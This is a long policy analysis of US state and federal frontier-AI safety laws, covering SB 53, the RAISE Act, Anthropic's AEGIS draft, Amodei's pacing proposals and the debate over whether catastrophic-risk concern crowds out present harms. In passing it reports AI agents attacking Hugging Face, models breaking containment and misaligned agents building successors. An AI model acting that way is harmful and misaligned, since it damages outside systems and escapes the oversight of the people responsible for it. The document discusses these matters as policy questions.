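Supporters of the catastrophic-risk laws want AI's benefits too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he began as a biologist and moved into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies build the technology, and so isn't fixed. Senator Scott Wiener, Assembly Member Alex Bores (who sponsored New York's RAISE Act) and the advocacy group Encode (a co-sponsor of SB 53) think companies won't take enough care unless someone obliges them to.

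### Why companies may take too little care

A developer keeps the revenue from an early release, but if a disaster follows, it can lose no more than it owns, and the victims bear the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that extra testing costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. The testing is then worth $500 million to society. But a developer worth $500 billion avoids an expected loss of only $50 million, even if the courts would take everything it has, so it saves money by skipping the testing. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law in full but says it is not enough alone, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

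Competition makes the problem worse. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores imagines a company that spends six months on safety testing while a rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one, even though nobody wants to cause harm. Bores adds that labs have already begun to shorten their safety evaluations.

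Competition can also encourage safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). But rivals don't have to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei concedes that one company defecting is enough to endanger the public.

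Yoshua Bengio seems to have less faith in change from inside. In October 2026, Hashim's publication, Transformer, quoted him advising people who prioritise safety to leave frontier AI companies. If many did, the Race to the Top would become much weaker. A disclosure law might restore some of its strength, because recruits and customers can only reward safety practices they know about.

The leading AI labs signed another voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reposts an Axios article. But a company might drop its promises once keeping them becomes expensive. Amodei said in June 2025 that companies' incentives to be open might change as their models became more powerful, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supported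 SB 1047, wrote in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024) that whistleblowers had already shown some companies ignoring their own protocols.

SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its safety framework, but Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that a company can drop a promise by publishing an updated policy. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing voluntary policy. The document that California can enforce may therefore not be the one that guides Anthropic's decisions.

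The last step in the argument is that some mistakes cannot be corrected afterwards. Encode agrees that the state should prosecute anyone who uses AI to make a biological weapon, but by then it may be too late to prevent the deaths. In response to the complaint that there was little evidence of AI causing mass casualties, Lessig asked whether the same lack of evidence was a reason not to regulate bioengineering. He noted that most people discuss severe AI risks as probabilities, such as a 10% chance in ten years, and thought there would be no reason for a law only if it were certain that a disaster could not happen.

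Supporters therefore conclude that a narrow legal minimum is justified even though nobody knows the probabilities. This is plausible for a law as light as SB 53, because a small reduction in a very large risk would justify requiring a few documents. But the law has to reduce the risk at least a little, and Bores's own example gives reason to doubt that it would. Under SB 53, his careful company could still cut its testing from six months to three, as long as it changed its framework and published the change. His original bill would have done more, since it barred developers from releasing a model that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. The 2026 amendments aligned the act with SB 53, which has no such ban.

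### Why supporters deny the trade-off

Senator Scott Wiener's main answer to the opportunity-cost argument is that SB 53 requires little that companies have not already promised. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from his office, describes the bill as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, so that they all compete on the same terms. It also presents the bill as a way to spread AI's benefits, because SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, complained in the release that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

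A critic can fairly ask what the law adds if companies already do all this. Lessig answered in 2024 that SB 1047 "makes real" what companies claim to be doing, because outside auditors would check the protocols and whistleblowers could report breaches safely. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections but dropped the audits, so only part of his answer still applies.

Supporters also stress how few companies the laws cover. In reply to objections to the original RAISE Act, Encode pointed out that the bill applied only to developers spending at least $100 million on computing. Bores told TechSpective that it also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so that nobody could escape the law by shrinking a product. Encode also rejects Andrew Ng's comparison with electric motors, arguing that a motor becomes dangerous only after somebody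 builds it into something else, while a frontier model can write malicious code without further engineering.

Bores cites New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017 and extended data-security duties to other businesses in 2019. Wall Street firms did not move to Delaware, and the attorney general has won cases and settlements against companies that fell short. This is decent evidence that big firms won't leave a state because it requires them to write and follow a security plan, but weaker evidence that the requirement would prevent catastrophes. Data breaches happen often enough for regulators to see which companies are careless, but they would need to identify carelessness about pandemic risk before a pandemic happens.

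Encode's favourite comparison for AI safety rules is the seatbelt. Having to fit seatbelts did not make American carmakers fall behind, and Encode argues that the belts let people have both speed and safety. It adds that safety standards stop one irresponsible company from disrupting the whole industry. Lessig similarly likened the shutdown capability in SB 1047 to circuit breakers in an electrical grid. A business building on somebody else's model might value that model more if its developer could stop a runaway failure. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, argued in Wiener's release that Americans need to trust AI before the country can benefit fully from it.

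Engineers can test a seatbelt in a crash, however, while SB 53 requires no safeguards, only that each company describe the ones it uses. The seatbelt comparison fits the FRONTIER Act's minimum standards much better, although those would also cost more. As for trust, Andreas Stuhlmüller, a supporter quoted in the release, runs Elicit, which uses AI to help people make evidence-based decisions. His support suggests that at least some businesses selling AI's near-term benefits don't see SB 53 as a threat, but it doesn't show whether the public will trust AI more.

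Supporters also claim that safeguards against catastrophe protect people from everyday harms, since a company that gets better at catching a would-be terrorist should also get better at catching ordinary criminals. Bores does not extend this claim to every harm, and told TechSpective that RAISE was not about algorithmic bias or discrimination, which other bills address.

### Salib's "bird in the hand"

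Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is generally sceptical of AI regulation but makes an exception for catastrophe. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who agree that AI could cause large disasters and that targeted rules are needed. Each had nevertheless opposed a bill that targeted those disasters. Salib wrote it in June 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the original RAISE Act and while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

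Frazier (2025), in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, argued that the bill would itself do harm. Frazier objected that it required "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce risk, when researchers had not agreed on what those were. Judges with little training in AI would have to decide, and later courts might feel bound by their early errors. A short-staffed attorney general might go after the smallest labs, because the largest have the best lawyers. Developers would protect themselves with ever-longer test reports, which Frazier called "accountability theatre". If other states passed similar laws, their courts could interpret the same words differently, and a lab might face a succession of auditors applying different interpretations.

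Salib grants that much of this is true but thinks it proves too much. Every law contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of money, and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. A vague standard also has an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because it lets companies choose the ones that least obstruct their work. He then argues that his opponents missed three things:

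- RAISE and SB 1047 were already good by their critics' own criteria. They exempted small companies, let only the state sue and capped the penalties.
- One state law cannot create a patchwork. Other states could copy it, and Congress could still override bad laws if they appeared.
- No federal safety law was coming. The Trump administration opposed the idea, so blocking the states would leave the country with nothing for years, while the technology changed rapidly.

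Events since then have mostly supported his view. The Senate struck out the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports. New York brought its law into line with California's and Illinois passed its own frontier bill, so states did copy one another, while Congress has still enacted nothing.

Salib saw little reason to expect a better federal bill any time soon, but this was too pessimistic, as one appeared within a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft, which included a clause overriding state laws for three years. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support it. Salib's opponents could not have predicted this either, and it would have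 been reckless to leave the states with no law in the hope that a better federal bill would appear.

Frazier's side got much of the clarity it wanted. Governor Hochul also thought New York's act was too vague and had it amended before it took effect. The amended law leaves judges less to interpret, but the attorney general also has less to enforce. Frazier's doubts about auditors now apply to the FRONTIER Act, which depends on licensed verifiers.

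Salib's argument works best for a law that leaves room for stronger ones. A weak state law does not stop Congress or another state from doing more. A weak federal law that overrides the states could stop them from doing more, so it may be wiser to reject such a law even if it could pass now. Many supporters of SB 53 reasoned this way in 2026, when Congress had actual bills to consider.

### The demand for more than disclosure

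Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step but a woefully inadequate model for a federal law. The group objects that the law lacks systematic checks and doesn't require a company's plan to be any good. A developer could more or less announce that it does nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. If a company finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, SB 53 doesn't require it to reduce that risk. The law also gives officials no emergency powers to use if a disaster is imminent.

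The group also worries that a national law could become outdated. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend its own statute, but Congress may take years to change a law that everyone agrees is out of date. The group therefore wants a federal agency to be able to adjust which developers a law covers and what they must report. Newsom himself said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

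By June 2026 Anthropic had reached a similar view. It had supported the state disclosure laws, but in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* it called transparency "no longer sufficient" and argued that Congress should not override state laws unless it replaced them with something at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

The company's AEGIS draft, which leaked in October, looked to many supporters like a retreat from that. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thinks it would leave people less protected than existing law does. He argues, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to avert a catastrophe. Only the federal government could then act, and it would first have to show a court that no alternative would prevent the disaster.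 Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed to another weakness. Since the evaluators hired to prevent Bores's race to the bottom would need no licence, they would start one of their own, competing to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft never contained everything the company wanted. In his statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he pointed out that a court could halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, and that developers would have to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. He promised to make clear that states keep a role in regulating a lab's own capacity to shut down a model, and said the company was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". Bullock, despite his criticism, called the draft "pretty reasonable".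 He thought weakening the emergency powers might make some sense if one feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked. The forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June gave that fear some basis.

### Amodei's pacing proposals

In September 2026 Amodei went much further and called for slower AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He warned that misaligned agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

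On 30 November he outlined what a law should contain. Stanton and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) give the details:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model, and the government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
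- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A significantly stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it could help build the next one.
- The government could also block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The waiting period, the newest idea here, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with no human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and Freedom Bunker reports that an agency could extend it. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new models, with an exception for safety research.

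This restriction would limit near-term benefits fairly little. Hospitals and laboratories could still use the new model during the wait, though each later generation of models would arrive somewhat more slowly. The delay could also shrink the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a wait of two to three months delayed the next model by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. He would offset this by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights. His plan to slow down safely therefore depends heavily on effective export controls.

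Some safety researchers think the plan is still too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says nothing in it would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, case-by-case testing could simply give companies a stamp of approval to carry on. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits AI will bring.

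### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks such proposals are really meant to protect Anthropic from competition. He accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he predicted that a federal testing body would become a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in line, as Americans do for driving licences, while China moved ahead. When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks objected that big labs could absorb its fixed costs but businesses making small custom models could not.

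The usual reply is that small companies are exempt. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's June framework, for instance, has revenue and spending thresholds that only the largest developers would cross. A firm that adapts a small model for an insurance company is far below them. The exemption is a weaker answer to Frazier's version of the complaint, because a company approaching the threshold has to prepare for the rules before they apply.

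Ya Libnan answers Sacks differently, arguing that small models are dangerous too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Supporters can't comfortably combine this reply with the argument that the laws do little harm to start-ups because they exempt small models. If small models are too dangerous to exempt, the exemption leaves a gap in the law, and closing it would impose the burdens that Sacks describes.

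His prediction of a queue doesn't fit SB 53 or RAISE, since neither makes a developer wait for approval. It fits Amodei's plan better, because compulsory testing by the government or organizations it licenses could delay useful models if there were too few testers. Frazier warned in 2025 that qualified auditors were scarce.

Motives are harder to judge. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. But Lessig pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if they expected the law to crush their rivals. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety is the developers' job, but this alternative leaves the public relying on companies whose motives he distrusts.

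Companies can also capture a law by making it too lenient. Timothy Noah (2026) argues, in the summary of *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, that the country needs regulation but should not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. AEGIS partly supports this worry, because its weakest provisions are the ones that would constrain Anthropic. Bullock liked Amodei's November essay but objected that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, which in his view attempted none of the sensible things the essay describes. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports that bill.

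## The case for putting present harms first, and whether catastrophe crowds them out

Sacks suspects that AI companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that hurt their rivals. Critics on the left of the debate suspect that the warnings draw attention away from harm the companies' products already cause. They want legislators to deal first with everyday harms such as biased decisions, deepfakes and exploited labour. Many also claim that concern about catastrophe crowds out these harms, leaving less attention, money and law to address them. Their moral argument doesn't depend on this claim, but their objection to laws such as SB 53 mostly does, because a law against disasters leaves the victims of a biased algorithm worse off only if it takes something away from them.

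### Documented injuries before predicted ones

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, responded in a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

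They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they thought it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and left out harms that were already happening, including companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to describing AI systems as minds, because it shifts responsibility from the people who build and deploy a system to the system itself. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists and the workers who develop PTSD from filtering the systems' outputs.

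Their main demand was for transparency. They wanted companies to be required to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to be held accountable for what their products generate. SB 53 also requires transparency, but chiefly about how a company tests for and manages catastrophic risk. A separate California statute, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Newsom signed it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047.

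The best argument for putting present harms first is probably that legislators can more easily learn whether their laws work. If a state makes deepfake pornography a crime, it can count complaints and prosecutions over the next few years, ask victims what would have helped, and amend the law if it isn't working. If a law is meant to prevent AI-assisted pandemics and no pandemic follows, the law may have worked or may have been pointless, and legislators have no obvious way to tell which.

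Fairness is another argument for putting present harms first. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that AI disproportionately harms marginalised communities, which also have little say in how companies and governments design, use and regulate it. In one of their examples, a company finds that its software for screening job applicants is racially biased. Civil society sees a violation of people's rights, while the company may see mainly a risk to its reputation. The people who define the risk therefore have a lot of influence over which problems get fixed.

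To show how much a focus on catastrophe leaves out, one review examined 167 papers on the harms of foundation models and generative AI. It sorted the harms into 14 categories, covering effects on individuals, society and the natural world. A large share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. The review describes a "visibility gap" between these real-world consequences and the speculative risks that dominated the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, both in 2023.

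The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a wide range of problems, but much weaker evidence of which are most serious, because it counts what academics chose to write about. Its searches also ended in 2023, before the catastrophic-risk laws existed and before AI agents could do much harm on their own.

Some harms hardly appear in the American debate. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, stress AI's use of hardware, energy and water, and say that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet AI affects today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that neither side of the usual argument describes harm in poorer countries well. It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation campaigns had done damage even before large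 language models arrived.

### What the industry gains from talk of doom

The best-known slogan for this position comes from a June 2023 *Nature* editorial, which told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly critique of the editorial, quotes a passage that calls "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The editorial argued that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that the doomsday story lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of AI's risks and how to regulate them.

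In a 2023 Scientific American article, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender objected to the evidence behind warnings of AI catastrophe. They argued that policy should follow good science, and that too much AI research came from corporate laboratories or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. They criticized, among other work, a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

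The charge of hype is weaker than it was in 2023, when AI systems that pursue harmful actions on their own could reasonably be called imaginary. OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face. The complaint about sources has held up better, because much of what the public knows about the dangers of frontier models still comes from the companies that sell them. Andrew Maynard's July 2026 essay *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* uses differences between the companies' safety and compliance frameworks to examine how they choose which risks to prioritise.

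The two groups of risks are also harder to separate than the slogan suggests, because experts' top concerns include both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three risks they most feared would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks, a catastrophic risk, came first, chosen by 26.8%. The centralisation of power, which the DAIR statement counted among present harms, came second with 23.5%. Disinformation followed with 22.1%, then the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. Random choices would have given every risk 12.5%, so even the top concern got only about twice the share expected by chance.

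The UN compact article reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But the committee also said it could not rule out catastrophic risks, and it worried about the lack of early-warning indicators.

### Resilience as the neglected defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) share some of these doubts but take AI's power seriously, and they offer the most developed recent alternative to the frontier laws. Their paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sorts people by whether they take AI's transformative potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations, that stand between a new capability and its effects on society.

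Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI chief executives say yes to the first question and no to the second. These executives expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, so they see slowing the technology down as the main way to keep people safe. Others make the opposite mistake and treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, so that technology must always adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think slowing change can buy time, but protecting the status quo for its own sake impedes progress.

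They want a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment is only one part, and they consider resilience the most neglected part. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and wants to make it the central goal of AI policy. A hospital with tested backups can recover from ransomware whether or not the attackers used AI, and no matter whose model they used.

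Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a safeguard at five large companies protects people only until somebody else releases a similarly capable model without it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already recommended resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk. They also warned that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI develops like earlier technologies.

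That is a reason to doubt licensing schemes and bans, but SB 53 isn't drastic. Reports of serious incidents might even help people prepare for the next one. Resilience also works much better against some dangers than others. A company can restore its files after a cyberattack, but preparation for a pandemic can only limit the number of deaths. Developers pay for safety frameworks and transparency reports, while taxpayers would pay much of the cost of stronger hospitals and public services, so it is hard to see how disclosure laws would cause resilience to be neglected.

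### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the claim about crowding out into a formal argument. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter DAIR was attacking, so the paper is partly a reply from one side, but anyone can check its reasoning. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk, by which it mainly means human extinction, has four effects:

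- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame the public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute the premises.

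On the evidence so far, this part of the argument fails. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the paper argues that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that it increased both the investment and the fear. Extra investment also wouldn't necessarily distract from present problems, since some of it could go towards fixing them.

Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. The paper attributes their influence to money and existing power. This seems right, but it leaves room for a more modest complaint. An executive who would have met a minister anyway may still use the meeting to discuss superintelligence instead of biased hiring software.

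The paper found little evidence that companies frame the debate around future risks. It noted that Google had taken its Gemini image generator offline because of biased and inaccurate pictures, and that OpenAI whistleblowers accused the company of restricting what employees could tell regulators about safety. That finding looks weaker in late 2026, now that Dario Amodei has published long essays about the danger and Anthropic has drafted its own bill. But the paper also predicted that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because it would make them want more of it. Events support that prediction. Mowshowitz notes that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The Hugging Face attack probably contributed more to that request than anything an executive wrote.

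The evidence on whether catastrophic risk distracts politicians from present harms has changed the most. To argue that it doesn't, Swoboda and colleagues cited Newsom's bills on deepfakes, his veto of SB 1047, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Since then Newsom has signed SB 53, New York and Illinois have followed, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, though not out of concern about extinction. Legislators now spend some of their time on future AI, but it doesn't follow that they spend less on present harms.

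The second premise is that attention to one kind of risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues think attention to extinction may even increase attention to other risks. They cite an earlier analysis which found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued. They concede that there could be some distraction. For instance, a person worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

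This concession matters more than the paper suggests. A critic need only show that one useful law on present harms failed because legislators were busy with catastrophe, not that all four effects occur or that the distraction is large. The premises about investment and executives then become irrelevant, and the question is about particular budgets, committees and bills. In reply to complaints about the UK summit, the paper argues that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits concentrate on warming more than on habitat loss. This is reasonable, but it grants that the summit's agenda was narrow, which was much of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' complaint.

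### Three experiments on public opinion

The best direct test of the argument comes from three online survey experiments with 10,800 members of the public, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

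Participants in the three treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as an existential threat, one about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Because this question seemed to mix likelihood with impact, the second and third experiments also asked how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how large its impact would be.

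If the distraction argument held for individuals, people who had just read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the average difference between the two groups. The adjusted p-values account for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
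|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
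| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing an existential disaster, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In the first experiment, the headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harm. In the third, participants in every group thought immediate harm was more likely than existential harm and AI was more capable of causing it, but they rated the impact of the two about the same.

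One result suggests that reading about catastrophe can distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. It had no British participants, so a difference between the countries could in principle explain this, but chance is the simpler explanation. The article's text reports no *consistent* evidence of distraction, a more careful claim than its title makes. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

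The treatment was also mild. Five headlines shifted fear of their subject by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so it would be surprising if they had displaced other fears. Years of news coverage might do more. Participants also didn't have to choose between harms on the separate rating scales, since they could give both kinds a 9. The researchers did ask some participants to rank harms and to say which policies they supported, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

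The bigger problem for the dispute over legislation is that institutions have to choose between risks even when individuals don't. A committee has a fixed number of hearings, and a foundation has a fixed amount to give away each year. Public worry about bias could stay just as high while a committee chair uses the hearing for extinction risk. The chair's decision depends on lobbyists, staff, donors and party leaders, none of whom the experiments studied. The results offer some reassurance, because politicians who want votes have a reason to address what worries voters most, though those worries are only one influence on an agenda.

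### What states have enacted

State laws show legislators' priorities more directly. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, while Levine's figures for 2025 show far more states with laws on deepfakes. Concern about catastrophe has therefore not crowded out everyday harms in the number of statutes, though it may have done so in other ways.

Counting laws is a crude measure, because a deepfake law can be a short amendment to the criminal code, while SB 53 and its predecessor took up much of two legislative sessions. The three states with frontier laws are a better test, since any crowding out should be worst there. All three regulated chatbots in 2025. New York adopted rules for companion chatbots in the spring, months before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy in August. Newsom signed SB 243 in October, two weeks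 after SB 53. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them.

Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots the day he signed SB 243, saying it was so broad that it might stop minors from using such products altogether. He objected to the bill's burden, much as he had with SB 1047, so the veto does not seem to be a case of catastrophic risk crowding out present harms. Bills on present and future harms have often had the same opponents, namely companies and governors who worry about innovation, and this opposition has probably hurt both kinds of bill more than competition between them has.

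Some legislators have tried to address present harms and catastrophic risks in the same bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write and publish a "public safety and child protection plan", with whistleblower protection and third-party audits for large frontier developers. Companies and members of the public could report safety incidents to the attorney general. A sponsor who wants votes for a frontier bill has a good reason to add child protection, which voters already care about, so concern about catastrophe may lead to everyday protections as well.

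Work on catastrophic risk may still have crowded out some work on present harms. A legislature's technology committee can study only so many subjects in a session, and statute books do not record the bills that nobody had time to draft. Expertise may be scarcer than time, because few people understand how AI companies test their models, and those who work on the risk of biological weapons could be working on discrimination instead. The evidence shows only that the states that did most about catastrophe kept legislating about everyday harm.

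There is less evidence about money. The large sums that a few wealthy donors have given to AI safety would not necessarily have gone to work on present harms, though critics sometimes treat them as money lost to other causes. Some donors who fear human extinction might otherwise have funded work on asteroids or pandemics rather than research on biased hiring software. Showing crowding out would require finding grants that a foundation took away from work on present harms, or a field that shrank as AI safety grew. The studies of attention and funding that Swoboda and colleagues cite found no such decline, but they end in 2023.

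### Preemption

A federal law could displace everyday protections more directly, by overriding the state laws that contain them. Anthony Cimino of Anthropic wrote in his reply to the draft's critics that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not limit state regulation. Supporters of a catastrophic-risk law may therefore have to offer preemption in return for votes, and that preemption could cover state laws that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

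Anthropic's AEGIS draft is the clearest case so far. Baker Botts explains that it would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Cimino says it lets states go on protecting children and whistleblowers, preserves state common law on liability, and is worded to favour the states where there is doubt. Common law means the rules that judges have built up through their decisions, such as the rule that a company must pay for injuries its carelessness causes. If his description is accurate, the draft would leave most everyday protections in place. A parent could still sue over a chatbot that encouraged a child to self-harm, and state laws on deepfakes would stand.

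The clause would mostly remove the states' own laws on catastrophe. One critic in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions said it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Alex Bores said the draft was weaker than existing state laws in some areas, including internal use, reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk covered. So the clause should worry people who want strong rules on catastrophe much more than it should worry critics who put present harms first.

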